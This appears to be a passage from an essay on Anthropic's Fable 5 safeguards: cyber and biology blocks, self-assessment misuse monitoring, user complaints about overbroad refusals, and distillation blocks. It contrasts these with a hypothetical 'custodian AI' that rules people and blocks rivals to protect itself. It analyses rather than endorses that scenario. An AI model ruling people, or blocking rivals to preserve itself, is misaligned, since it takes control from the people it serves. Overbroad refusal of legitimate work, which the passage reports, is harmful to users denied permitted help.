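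Some of the change in cybersecurity came from a new policy rather than better detection. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which computers run. Attackers often lack the source code, so a request to search a compiled program is more likely to come from an attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these requests are innocent, but it tries to block them all. Like a ban on computers, this rule relies on a feature that is easier to recognise than a person's purpose.

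Detection should also improve as models do. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. With Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Each check takes little computing power because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to read a short instruction and write a few words.

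At a 1% false-positive rate, if one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the method would flag about 13 harmless conversations for each harmful one it caught. These false alarms matter less than they would for a blocking classifier, because the assessment comes after the user has an answer and includes a priority score for human review.

A more capable Claude model is better at assessing conversations but also more useful to attackers, so k can fall while L rises. A custodian AI might have less of this problem, because it could improve its monitoring without making the people it ruled more capable.

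The other reason for the change was that false alarms were bad for business. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that many users had called the safeguards overly broad. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the blocks as "intentionally broad" and asks users to report mistakes so that the company can narrow the safeguards. Anthropic also doesn't charge for cyber requests that it blocks before Fable produces any output, so a false alarm can directly reduce its income. It does charge for biology requests blocked at that stage, and says that false positives are less common for biology.

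Anthropic expected complaints about the biology block before the launch but kept it until it had a better classifier, so users' frustration alone was not enough to change the rules. But without customers who wanted answers, Anthropic would have had much less reason to spend several weeks writing exceptions for lab results and symptoms. An indifferent custodian AI would have no such reason, so its detection could improve for centuries without the people under it becoming any freer.

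### When helpful and harmful work look alike

Even after the August update, Fable 5 sent virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had a strong reason to allow this work, because it considers biology and medicine the area where AI could do the most good. But helpful and harmful work can involve the same steps. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

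A vaccine researcher and someone making a weapon might send the same request, and even a classifier that interpreted it perfectly could not identify which of them had sent it. Anthropic has therefore started to let life scientists and security teams apply for verification, and those who pass can use models with more permissive safeguards. The company can then keep the broad rule for everyone else.

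Anthropic usually knows little about a user beyond what appears in the conversation, whereas a custodian AI could watch a laboratory for years. Many requests that look ambiguous to Anthropic might be clearly harmless to an observer who knew what the researcher did next. This extra information favours targeted restriction, if the AI has a reason to look. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic itself began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to help it identify and reduce false positives. Customers gave up some privacy and might eventually face narrower restrictions in return.

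### Who sets the margin

Anthropic also blocks some requests that could help people build rival AI systems. Its classifiers screen for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another, and for what Anthropic calls a "narrow set" of tasks in developing advanced language models. Anthropic says it is concerned that others could release distilled models without proper safeguards, although the block also protects the company from competitors. Anthropic can limit its blocks to a few kinds of AI development because a company can survive having competitors, but a custodian AI that might lose everything to a rival would have reason to block far more.

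The comparison is limited because people at Anthropic, not the classifiers, set the margin. A classifier loses nothing by missing a dangerous request or blocking a harmless one. The Fable safeguards are therefore evidence of how a company weighs these two errors, but not of what an AI would choose to protect itself.

Anthropic is also under more pressure than an indifferent custodian AI to avoid false alarms, because its users can leave. But its classifiers are far from perfect monitors, so it needs a safety margin for a reason that a custodian AI might not have. Most of its experience is with restricting use under uncertainty. The biology launch is more relevant to an AI that could eventually classify everything correctly. Anthropic expected to get better at separating harmless from dangerous biology, but blocked nearly all of it in the meantime. Because it wanted people to use the model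 for biology, it finished enough of that work to lift part of the ban within two months.
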